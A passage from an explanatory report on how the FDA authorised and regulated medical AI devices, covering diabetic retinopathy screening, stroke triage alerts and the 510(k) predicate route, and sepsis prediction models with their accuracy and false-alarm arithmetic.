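| Labelling with instructions, warnings and trial results | Warnings that the software does not detect glaucoma or other eye diseases |

In the repeat study, 23 of the 24 people received the same result all ten times, across three operators and two cameras. The other person received one positive and nine negative results.

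These requirements make particular sense for autonomous software. When a program marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram, a radiologist still reads the image and may correct the program's errors. If IDx-DR misses the disease, the patient may go home for a year without anyone having looked at the photographs. The FDA named false negatives as the main risk. The operator can also cause an error by taking a blurred photograph, so the operator, camera and software have to be tested together in ordinary clinics. Autonomy also affects liability. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer assumes liability by contract, which is exceptional in medicine.

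The FDA judged the product to be of moderate risk because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening can catch a missed case. It did not require a trial showing that fewer patients lost their sight. Accuracy is a better guide to benefit for retinopathy than for many other diseases, because doctors have effective treatments and good evidence that finding the disease early protects sight.

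The special controls also applied to competitors that used 510(k) clearance. EyeArt was cleared in August 2020 (Innolitics, 2020) and AEYE-DS in November 2022 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2022). *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) describes three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients. Digital Diagnostics also tested a newer version of its system, which needs one image per eye from a cheaper handheld camera, at eight primary care sites (*Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*). The first product's controls required clinical data, so 510(k) clearance passed on that requirement here rather than gaps in evidence.

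Separate trials don't show which product is best, however. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from US veterans, in which sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. The researchers did not name the products, so a clinic can't use the results to choose one.

### Payment after authorisation

Payment arrangements followed within four years. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association accepted autonomous AI for eye examinations in its 2020 standards of care. The organisation that runs a widely used set of quality measures for health plans also began counting the AI examination towards them. In January 2021 doctors gained a billing code for it, 92229.

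At first, the regional contractors of Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, each set their own price for the screening. Medicare's usual formula covered staff time and equipment but not software, so for 2022 Medicare based a national rate on the value of another eye service. Digital Diagnostics welcomed this, arguing that Medicare's policies can set the standard for other insurers.

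Medicare's rate was $45.36, and the median price that private insurers negotiated was $127.81, according to Fortune (2024). By 2026 Medicare's rate had risen 3% to $46.76. Optos' *2026 Retinal Imaging CPT Codes and Rates* (2026) lists lower rates for photographs that people read remotely, at $30.39 if a doctor interprets them and $18.70 if other staff review them.

### How many patients had the test

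Few patients have had the examination. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports that Shah and colleagues searched the records of 4.96 million people with diabetes at 62 US healthcare organisations. From 2021 to 2023, 3,440 of these patients, fewer than one in a thousand, had an AI examination under the new code. The rate was 58 per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023.

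Insurance claims also show low use. Zhang, Jin and colleagues, in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found 14,133 uses of AI software among 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Three-quarters were for a single heart test, leaving 3,558 for the eye examination and all other products combined. Yet eye screening is one of the more widely used kinds of medical AI. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* examined 11 billion claims up to June 2023 and found that only products for coronary artery disease and diabetic retinopathy had passed 10,000 claims.

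Billing records miss examinations that clinics pay for themselves or provide under a fixed payment per patient. The manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system. Even if the records missed nine in ten AI examinations, fewer than 1% of the patients in Shah and colleagues' data would have had one.

### Whether more patients get screened

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre. They were randomised to either an AI examination during their appointment or a referral to an eye doctor with scripted advice on why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group.

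The 100% figure partly reflects the design, since the people in the AI group were already in the building. The follow-up rate among flagged patients is more informative. The software flagged 25 people, and 16 (64%) went on to see an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% in the referral group, but those patients had not been told that they had a disease. The software also produced many false alarms. A retina specialist's review of the images gave an estimated specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 did not have the disease. Retinopathy is less common in young people, and the FDA had not authorised the software for them.

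Adults may respond similarly to an immediate result. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend a specialist appointment. Researchers at Johns Hopkins studied 3,745 adults who attended its eye institute after a referral. African American patients made up 64.9% of those the AI had referred and 44.4% of those doctors had referred (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities*, 2026). Clinics with the AI may have served more African American patients, but *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for social and clinical differences and still found that AI screening was associated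 with attendance by patients at higher risk. The lead researcher, T. Y. Alvin Liu, said the effect on patients' long-term vision was still unknown.

### Payment or workflow

The low fee is one plausible reason for the low use. A camera can cost up to $20,000, according to Fortune. To recover that, a clinic needs about 430 examinations at the 2026 Medicare rate, or about 160 at the median private price, before paying for staff and the software licence. Large clinics can reach these numbers. KFF Health News describes a group of clinics that did about 700 examinations in a year, nearly a quarter of them positive. A practice that examines 100 diabetic patients a year would need more than four years at the Medicare rate to pay for the camera alone. Clinics that receive a fixed sum per patient may have even less reason to buy one, because they bear the cost now while any savings from preventing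 blindness come years later.

Yet use of the AI software barely rose after Medicare set a national price. Over the same two years, human-read remote imaging grew by 185% in Shah and colleagues' data, although Medicare pays less for it. Both need a camera and someone to operate it, so those requirements can't explain the difference in growth. The software's licence fee might, as might the difficulty of connecting a new product to a hospital's record system. But human-read imaging was rare too, with about 7,000 patients in five years, so most primary care clinics evidently don't photograph retinas at all.

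Taking the photographs is harder than the trial suggests. In a Temple University study, photographs from nine primary care sites were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics (MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images*). One institution that used IDx-DR for 1,052 consecutive adults gave patients eye drops when the software could not grade their photographs, and had people read images as a second check (*Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis*). That may be good care, but it requires some of the work that autonomous screening is supposed to save.

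England's experience also suggests that screening rates depend on organisation. Its national programme invites people with diabetes for eye photographs, which trained staff grade. In 2017–2018 it screened 82.7% of those it invited, according to Retinal Physician. The United States has no such programme, and fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes keep to the recommended screening. An algorithm can replace the person who reads the photograph, but someone still has to invite the patient, take the picture and arrange treatment.

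Workflow therefore seems to be the larger obstacle, but the two explanations overlap, because a higher fee could pay for the staff time the work requires. In *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute concludes that autonomous AI needs new payment models. It warns that paying a fee for each service would inflate costs, while existing fixed-payment schemes would give clinics too little incentive to adopt the technology. *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams* (Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann, 2026) describes the economic value of AI screening to US health systems as still poorly defined.

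FDA review of the first product took only three months once the company had its trial data, and Retinal Physician still lists just three authorised systems in 2026. A company considering a fourth would have to pay for a prospective study, compete with three established products and persuade clinics to start photographing eyes.

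## Stroke triage software cleared by comparison with earlier devices

In February 2018, two months before it authorised IDx-DR, the FDA granted a De Novo request for ContaCT, software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke and alerts a specialist. Its maker, Viz.ai, tested it on 300 stored scans, whereas IDx photographed 900 people in ordinary clinics to get IDx-DR authorised. Many companies have since brought similar products to market by comparing them with devices the FDA had already authorised.

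ContaCT searches for a large vessel occlusion, a clot in one of the main arteries that supply the brain. Doctors can often pull out the clot with a device threaded through the blood vessels, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits, and the specialist who does this may work at another hospital.

### From scan to alert

When a patient arrives with a suspected stroke, staff inject a dye and take a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the blood vessels. The hospital's system automatically sends a copy to Viz.ai's software. According to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces, the software first rejects unsuitable scans, such as those with missing slices or no visible dye. It then removes the skull from the image, outlines the large vessels and measures how far the dye extends along them. A clot stops the dye, so a short length suggests a blockage. If the length is below 60 mm,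 the software sends an alert to a specialist's phone.

The specialist can look at a compressed preview on the phone but has to open the full images on a diagnostic screen before deciding on treatment. Meanwhile the radiologist reads the scan as usual. The software does not mark the suspected clot or take any scan out of the radiologist's queue.

The last step is a simple rule that compares the measured length with a threshold, which the developers tuned on training scans. The specialist sees only the alert, without the measured length or any other finding. But a stroke specialist can check the images, unlike a family doctor who receives a result from IDx-DR.

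### The evidence for the first grant

The 300 scans came from two US sites, and about half of them showed a blockage. Neuroradiologists decided which scans did, and an additional reader settled disagreements. The software flagged 87.8% of the blockages (95% confidence interval 81.2% to 92.5%) and gave no alert for 89.6% of the other scans (83.7% to 93.9%). The FDA blacked out the company's performance targets in the public summary, so outsiders can't tell how high they were.

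Blockages are much rarer in practice than in this test set. If one scan in ten showed a blockage, about half of the alerts would be false at the same accuracy. The company also left out scans with thick slices, metal in the brain or badly timed dye. Hospitals will produce some scans like these, and those patients may get no alert.

Viz.ai also compared how quickly its software and usual care notified a specialist of a blockage. In usual care, the radiologist reads the scan, phones the specialist and notes the time in the report. Only 85 of the 300 reports gave this time, and 44 of those concerned blockages that the software had also found. In these 44 cases, notification took an average of 58.7 minutes in usual care and 7.3 minutes with the software. The software's alert came first in 42 of them.

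The 51-minute gap probably overstates the time saved. The software's times were measured in the test, not in hospital use, so they don't include the wait until a specialist looks at the phone. The comparison also omits the blockages that the software missed, about one in eight, where it would have saved no time. The FDA acknowledged that the choice of cases might bias the result but considered the difference too large for bias to explain. It is reasonable to conclude that the software is faster, if not by the full 51 minutes, since software that needs a few minutes will usually be quicker than a radiologist with a queue of scans.

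### From an earlier alert to earlier treatment

The FDA relied on published research for the benefit to patients. In one study it cited, Meretoja and colleagues estimated that each minute saved between the onset of a stroke and treatment gives the patient an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life. At that rate, saving 51 minutes would add about seven months, if each minute saved on the alert also brought treatment forward by a minute.

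Hospitals are unlikely to manage that. According to the FDA's summary, the software only notifies the specialist, so someone still has to assemble the team, prepare the operating room and perhaps transfer the patient. The software also can't shorten the journey to the first hospital. That journey is part of the time from the onset of symptoms to restored blood flow, for which the summary cites a median of 202 minutes for patients who went straight to a hospital that removes clots and 311.5 minutes for those who first went elsewhere.

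*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez et al., 2023) reports a trial in which four stroke centres in the Houston area switched on software of this kind in random order. Once it was running, clot removal began about 11 minutes sooner after the patient's arrival. There was no clear difference in how many patients could later live independently, but the trial had fewer than 250 patients, too few to rule out a worthwhile benefit.

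By the estimate the FDA cited, saving 11 minutes would add about six weeks of healthy life per patient. That would be a good result for a phone alert, although it is about a fifth of the gain from saving 51 minutes. The gain could be larger at small hospitals that have to transfer patients, because the specialist is farther away.

### Why an alert needed less proof than a diagnosis

Unlike IDx-DR, ContaCT does not replace a doctor's reading of the scan. If it misses a clot, a radiologist still reads the scan as usual. If it raises a false alarm, the specialist opens the images and dismisses it. The FDA therefore saw no major risks and judged that the benefit of an earlier alert clearly outweighed the few minutes a specialist might lose to a false alarm. Viz.ai didn't run a reader study either, arguing that the software gives no diagnosis beyond the alert.

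This reasoning assumes that doctors go on working as they did before. A radiologist who knows that the software has raised no alarm might put off reading a scan, and a specialist who gets many false alarms might start to ignore them, as doctors do with drug warnings. The FDA did list among the risks that alerts could push other patients' scans down the queue and that doctors could treat an alert as a diagnosis. It addressed these risks with special controls on testing and labelling, but tests on stored scans cannot show how doctors will adapt to the software.

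FDA's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage* (2020) sets out the controls that apply to every later product of this type. The manufacturer must describe the algorithm, plan its tests in advance and include enough patients from important subgroups to estimate accuracy in each. It must also show "effective triage", for example a shorter time until a doctor reviews the urgent images. The controls do not require a prospective study.

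### What the grant made possible

Each De Novo grant for an AI device has created a product code, a three-letter label for a type of device, and later applicants for 510(k) clearance can use the same code. Alshahrani found that companies had later obtained 181 clearances under codes created by 22 of the 40 De Novo grants on the FDA's list of AI devices. ContaCT's code accounts for 85 of these clearances, from 27 groups of manufacturers.

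| Type of software | Year of De Novo grant | Later 510(k) clearances |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for suspected large vessel occlusion | 2018 | 85 |
| Diagnosis support for breast MRI | 2017 | 21 |
| Polyp detection during colonoscopy | 2021 | 19 |
| Detection of wrist fractures on X-rays | 2018 | 9 |
| Guidance for taking heart ultrasound images | 2020 | 7 |
| Measurement of vital signs by camera | 2021 | 6 |

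The other 16 reused codes share 34 clearances. Companies have followed up 16 of the 19 grants made before 2023, so most of the 18 codes that nobody has reused are recent. The 85 clearances include Viz.ai's own updates, and some concern conditions other than stroke. Companies that share ContaCT's code also didn't necessarily name it as their predicate, because they could name any of its successors.

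### A later clearance, step by step

StrokeSENS LVO is a later product that also flags suspected large vessel occlusions on CT angiograms. To get 510(k) clearance, a company with such a product must first find a predicate, which could be ContaCT or any other cleared product of the same type. Lenz (2025) points out in *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* that developers can search the FDA's list of AI devices for a suitable one.

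The company then has to show that the intended use is the same. Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO* records that the software helps hospital networks and trained clinicians triage patients by flagging and communicating suspected blockages. The wording of ContaCT's intended use is very similar.

ContaCT measures the length of the dye-filled vessels and compares it with a threshold, while StrokeSENS LVO uses a machine-learning classifier to sort scans into two groups. Both can miss a clot or raise a false alarm, so the difference in technology raises no new safety questions, and the same kind of accuracy test works for both.

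| | ContaCT | StrokeSENS LVO |
|---|---|---|
| Stored scans in the test | 300 | 400 |
| Scans with a blockage | About half | 217 (54%) |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 89.4% |
| Specificity | 89.6% | 87.4% |
| Average time | 7.3 minutes from scan to alert | 0.75 minutes to process a scan |

The two products were tested on different scans, so the small differences in accuracy don't show which is better. The clinical evidence for StrokeSENS LVO is this retrospective test, with no comparison with the time radiologists take to notify a specialist and no trial of patient outcomes. Once the FDA had accepted that a faster alert helps patients, a later company mainly had to show that its alerts were about as accurate and arrived quickly.

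A manufacturer can often get changes to its own product cleared even faster. Viz.ai renamed ContaCT as Viz LVO, and in 2022 it applied for clearance of a new version with the same notification-only use. 510k Database's *K223042 Viz LVO ContaCT* shows that the FDA cleared it in 22 days through a Special 510(k), a shorter application for changes to a manufacturer's own device. For AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, the median time to clearance was 29 days for Special 510(k)s and 170.5 days for ordinary ones, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. The two De Novo grants that quarter took 328 and 485 days.

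### Chains of predicates

A cleared product can be the predicate for a later one, which creates chains. If product B differs slightly from A, C from B, and D from C, then D could be very different from A, and nobody has to compare the two.

A chain that leads back to a product without AI, like those Muehlematter and colleagues traced, is not necessarily a problem. The applicant still has to supply data on the new device, and a program that measures an organ automatically can reasonably be compared with one that helps a radiologist measure it by hand. The chain becomes a problem when the new software does something the first product never did, or when nobody has ever tested the benefit that all the products in the chain are supposed to share.

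Supporters of the predicate route can point to stroke triage as a success. Hospitals can choose among products from many manufacturers, each of which had to meet the special controls but did not have to repeat the first company's argument about the value of speed. In its order on triage software, the FDA argues more generally that the process reduces regulatory burdens and so gives patients better access to useful devices.

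Critics mainly argue that equivalence is not evidence of benefit. If an early alert does little for patients at a particular kind of hospital, no one will learn that from 85 more clearances. The evidence the FDA required of the first device therefore matters a great deal, because later devices inherit the requirement. Eye screening products need clinical data, while companies can meet the requirement for stroke triage products with stored scans. Alshahrani asks whether the special controls for heavily reused codes keep pace with the technology, but did not examine the decision summaries that might answer this. The FDA could ask for data on treatment times, and the Houston trial shows that hospitals can collect them.

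### Proposals to drop the review

Some officials and companies have argued that even this review is unnecessary. On 15 January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, proposed exempting 83 types of Class II device from 510(k) clearance. According to the American College of Radiology (2021), these devices included triage software and programs that help radiologists detect or diagnose cancer.

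In Compliance Magazine's *FDA Reverses HHS Action to Exempt Certain Medical Devices from 510(k) Requirements* reports that HHS proposed the exemptions without consulting the FDA and relied entirely on the number of problems reported for each type of device. The American College of Radiology and two other radiology societies urged HHS to drop the plan (American College of Radiology, *HHS Rejects Former Secretary 510(k) Exemption Proposals*, 2021). In April, under the new administration, HHS and FDA (2021) withdrew the proposal and called its basis flawed.

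A low number of reports is weak evidence that triage software is safe. If the software misses a clot and a radiologist finds it an hour later, the hospital may never attribute the delay to the software. A study by Babic and colleagues, cited by Alshahrani, examined 943 reports on 823 AI devices. Most described malfunctions, and many lacked the details needed to tell whether the AI had caused the problem.

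In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology software, asked for a narrower exemption. According to the FDA's notice (2025), a company with clearance for a triage product could launch other triage products without a new 510(k), and a company with clearance for detection or diagnosis software could do the same with other software in that group. Either company would have to monitor its products after launch, train users and disclose information about the software. The special controls would still apply.

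The main argument for the petition is that companies such as Aidoc have had to obtain a separate clearance for each new finding. Under the proposal, as described in AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, experienced companies would study new functions after launch instead of applying again, though they could still use the ordinary route. They would also have more freedom in choosing how to test their software, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

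The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the exemption would let companies launch entirely new products without FDA review, including ones based on new kinds of model, and not just make small changes to existing ones. It also noted that prospective trials of such software were still relatively scarce. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition.

The FDA had to answer within 180 days, or the law would have treated the petition as granted. It denied the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's reasoning that one clearance doesn't show that a company will test its next product well, because a new disease requires different data, expertise and ways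 of establishing the right answer.

The FDA supported this with its own experience. Over several years, it put on hold every 510(k) application that it later cleared under one code for such software, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had an authorised product of this kind. This is good evidence that the review catches poor testing, although the FDA did not report how many of the problems would have harmed patients.

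Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists would notice if a change made the software worse, since they see the images themselves. The FDA disagreed, using mammograms as an example. A radiologist often can't tell whether the software has correctly flagged a cancer until the patient has had a biopsy. Harrison.ai's argument is stronger for stroke triage, where the specialist can usually confirm or dismiss an alert by looking at the scan, but when the software misses a stroke, there is no alert for the specialist to check.

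The FDA's plans for exemptions follow the same logic. In February 2026 it proposed exempting 24 types of Class II device from clearance, such as blood pressure cuffs and porcelain teeth (Federal Register, 2026). The list contains no radiology software. It includes electronic stethoscopes, but only those that amplify, filter and transfer sound. A stethoscope with an algorithm that detects heart murmurs would still need clearance.

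### Approving updates in advance

In its reply to Harrison.ai, the FDA recommended predetermined change control plans to reduce the number of applications. A company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which discourages retraining a model on new data. With such a plan, the company describes its intended changes in its first application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new clearance.

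Suppose a manufacturer of stroke software wants to support a new brand of scanner. Its plan might require the retrained software to reach a sensitivity of at least 85% on at least 200 scans from the new machine. Under the plan, the company can release the software and update the labelling only if it passes this test.

The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025, but it had authorised some plans before then. In February 2023 it granted a De Novo request from Caption Health for software that estimates the share of the heart's blood pumped out with each beat. *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (Federal Register, 2026) contains the resulting special controls. The company must document each planned change, the methods for developing and testing it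 and the risks it could create. The labelling must state that the device has a plan, list the versions and explain how users will learn about changes.

The last requirement matters because a hospital may test software before buying it and then receive a different model a year later. The hospital can see from the version history that the model has changed, but it would have to repeat its test to find out how the new one performs on its own patients.

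A plan covers changes to an authorised device. It doesn't let a company launch a separate product for a new disease, which Harrison.ai wanted to do, and new devices of Caption Health's type still need 510(k) clearance. By Innolitics' count, the FDA authorised 86 AI devices in the second quarter of 2026, and the public records for 12 of them mentioned a plan.

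## Three sepsis prediction systems, one of them unreviewed

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which a patient's organs begin to fail. It accounts for a third of all hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Antibiotics and fluids help most when given early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But sepsis is easy to miss because its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, also occur in many milder illnesses.

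Software can look for sepsis in the patient's electronic record, which drug-interaction alerts also use but authorised AI devices almost never do. Three products that do nearly the same job reached hospitals by different routes. Epic, which makes one of the most widely used hospital record systems, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018 without FDA review. In April 2024 the FDA granted a De Novo request from Prenosis for Sepsis ImmunoScore. On 30 April 2026 it cleared a device from Bayesian Health, a company that grew out of research at Johns Hopkins University.

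### Inputs and methods

| | Epic Sepsis Model | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian Health's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | All adults in the emergency department or hospital | Adults whose doctor suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture | All adults in the emergency department or hospital |
| Timing | Every 15 minutes | Once, when a clinician orders it | Within an hour of new data |
| Inputs | Age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments, medication and procedures (version 2) | Up to 22: age, vital signs and blood tests | 115, including medical history, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and orders for specialist consultations |
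| Method | Logistic regression (version 1), boosted decision trees (version 2) | Random forest of 1,000 decision trees | Machine learning of an unstated type |
| Output | Score from 0 to 100, with an alert above a chosen threshold | Score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories | A flag reading "Sepsis Risk High" |
| FDA route | None | De Novo, 333 days | 510(k), 420 days |

Neither Epic's model nor ImmunoScore uses deep learning. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The developer could print all the weights on a page or two, though Epic treats its model as proprietary. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient's breathing rate is above a certain value, that ends in an estimate of risk. A random forest averages the estimates of many trees, each trained on a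 random sample of patients. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

ImmunoScore uses 1,000 decision trees, too many to follow by eye, so it shows how much each input raised or lowered the patient's score. Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, includes a sample screen for a patient with a score of 92. Very fast breathing and low blood pressure raised the score, while the platelet count and a kidney test lowered it. The contributions of all the inputs add up to the difference between the patient's score and the average score in the training data.

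The FDA (2026) summary for Bayesian Health's device describes its method only as machine learning. The device is the commercial form of a Johns Hopkins system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes TREWS as learning patterns in how a patient's measurements change over time and distinguishing several types of sepsis. Several techniques fit that description, so it is unclear whether the cleared device contains a neural network.

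### The Michigan test and the arithmetic of false alarms

Epic's model had been in use for about three years when University of Michigan researchers published a test of it in 2021, covering more than 38,000 hospital stays. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and an AUC of 0.63, only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from random scores. Its positive predictive value was 12%, so about seven in eight alarms were false.

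The predictive value follows from three numbers: the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of stays that involved sepsis. In Michigan the prevalence was about 6.6%. The formula divides the true alarms by all alarms:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.17 × 0.934)] = 0.0218 ÷ 0.1806 = 12%

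The same sum is easier to see with 1,000 typical stays.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

A doctor would have to check about eight patients with an alarm to find one with sepsis. The absence of an alarm is not very reassuring either, since 5.4% of the 819 patients without one have sepsis, compared with 6.6% of all patients.

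Even if the model had caught all 66 patients with sepsis, only 29% of its alarms would have been correct, because it would still have raised 159 false ones. Raising the specificity from 83% to 95% would have cut the false alarms to about 47, and 32% of alarms would have been correct even with a sensitivity of 33%.

Epic had reported better results from its own tests. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, by billing codes alone, which he called imprecise (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Billing codes record doctors' diagnoses, so a model tested against them scores better when it agrees with the doctors, even in cases where they needed no help.

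### Alarms that followed the doctor's suspicion

In a later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested whether the model identified sepsis before doctors did. They used about 77,000 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and recalculated the AUC several times, each time excluding more of the scores the model had produced late in a patient's illness.

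| Scores counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |
| Only those before any sign that doctors had begun treating sepsis | 0.47 |

On the last two sets of scores the model did about as well as chance, so it could not usefully identify patients whom doctors did not already suspect of having sepsis. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and these orders enter the record. The first version of Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already acted, and the software would then warn that doctor about the same patient. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that the data reflected the doctors' own judgment in this way, perhaps unintentionally.

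In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, signs of treatment appeared before the patient met the formal criteria, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*. A test that counts every score before the criteria are met therefore includes many that came too late to speed up treatment. The study is limited because it covers one medical centre and the record contains little information about a patient in the first hours. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had published evidence that the model helped patients when hospitals used it in other workflows. A poor forecast could still help if it prompted staff to recheck patients whose treatment had stalled, but the Michigan results give little reason to expect earlier diagnosis.

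Results also differed between hospitals. Published AUCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with boosted decision trees and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. Epic also stopped relying on billing codes to define sepsis and trained the model to predict it as most researchers define it, an infection together with a measurable decline in organ function.

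*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions side by side on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alarm from the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, a culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood when organs get too little oxygen. The new version therefore seems to have fixed much of what was wrong with the old one.

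Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts, with the scores hidden from doctors. The AUC was 0.89 over 198,494 hospital stays and emergency visits. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. At a threshold that caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, 11.4% of flagged patients had sepsis. That predictive value was no better than in Michigan, but the software caught far more cases.

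The AUC is high partly because of which patients the study included. About 68% of them went home from the emergency department, and few of those were likely to have sepsis. Ranking someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia raises the AUC but doesn't help doctors. Among patients admitted to hospital, who are much harder to tell apart, the AUC was 0.75.

Wong and colleagues also found that the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far too many alarms or far too few. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. A hospital that follows this advice will get no early warning for those patients.

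By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first. No regulator required those still on the first version to switch, although the second had been available for almost three years.

### How the FDA tested ImmunoScore

ImmunoScore is more like a laboratory test than an alarm. A clinician orders it for a patient already suspected of having sepsis, and it gives a result whether the risk is high or low. It has 22 inputs, 12 of them mandatory. The mandatory inputs include blood levels of C-reactive protein and procalcitonin, which rise during infection but which hospitals do not routinely measure. If any mandatory input is missing after three and a half hours, the software gives no score.

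Prenosis trained the model on 2,366 patients and tested it on others from three hospitals. Staff collected the data and blood samples as patients arrived. The company calculated the scores later, using frozen blood for the two unusual tests, so nobody used the scores to treat these patients. Three physicians from the patient's own hospital reviewed each record without seeing the score and decided by majority whether the patient had sepsis. The FDA prefers reviewers from other institutions, so Prenosis asked outside physicians to judge 70 of the cases again, and they agreed with the original verdict in 68.

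The AUC was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.86), above the goal of 0.75. The company also had to show that the share of patients with sepsis rose from each category to the next.

| Risk category | Patients | With sepsis | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3.0%) | 0 |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (12.7%) | 3 (1.9%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (36.6%) | 24 (8.7%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (69.7%) | 6 (18.2%) |

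If "high" and "very high" results count as alarms, the test has a sensitivity of 82%, a specificity of 66% and a positive predictive value of 40%. Its predictive value is much higher than that of Epic's first model, partly because 22% of these patients had sepsis. With the sensitivity and specificity it had in Michigan, Epic's model would have had a predictive value of about 35% in a group with the same rate of sepsis.

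Two details weaken the FDA's evidence. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 had already developed it when the software scored them, so for two-thirds of them the software recognised existing sepsis rather than predicting it. The decision summary also describes the three test hospitals as independent of those that Prenosis used to train and tune the model, but its tables list two of the three as tuning sites. Only Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which supplied about half of the patients, was not a training or tuning site.

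Prenosis has since led a larger study, *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* (Watson, Updike and colleagues, 2026). The ImmunoScore's AUC was 0.82 among 6,027 patients at seven hospitals, and ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 between hospitals. The best of the bedside scores that doctors add up by hand had an AUC of 0.72. The researchers again calculated the scores after the fact, so the study can't show whether patients do better when doctors have the ImmunoScore.

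### The special controls for sepsis software

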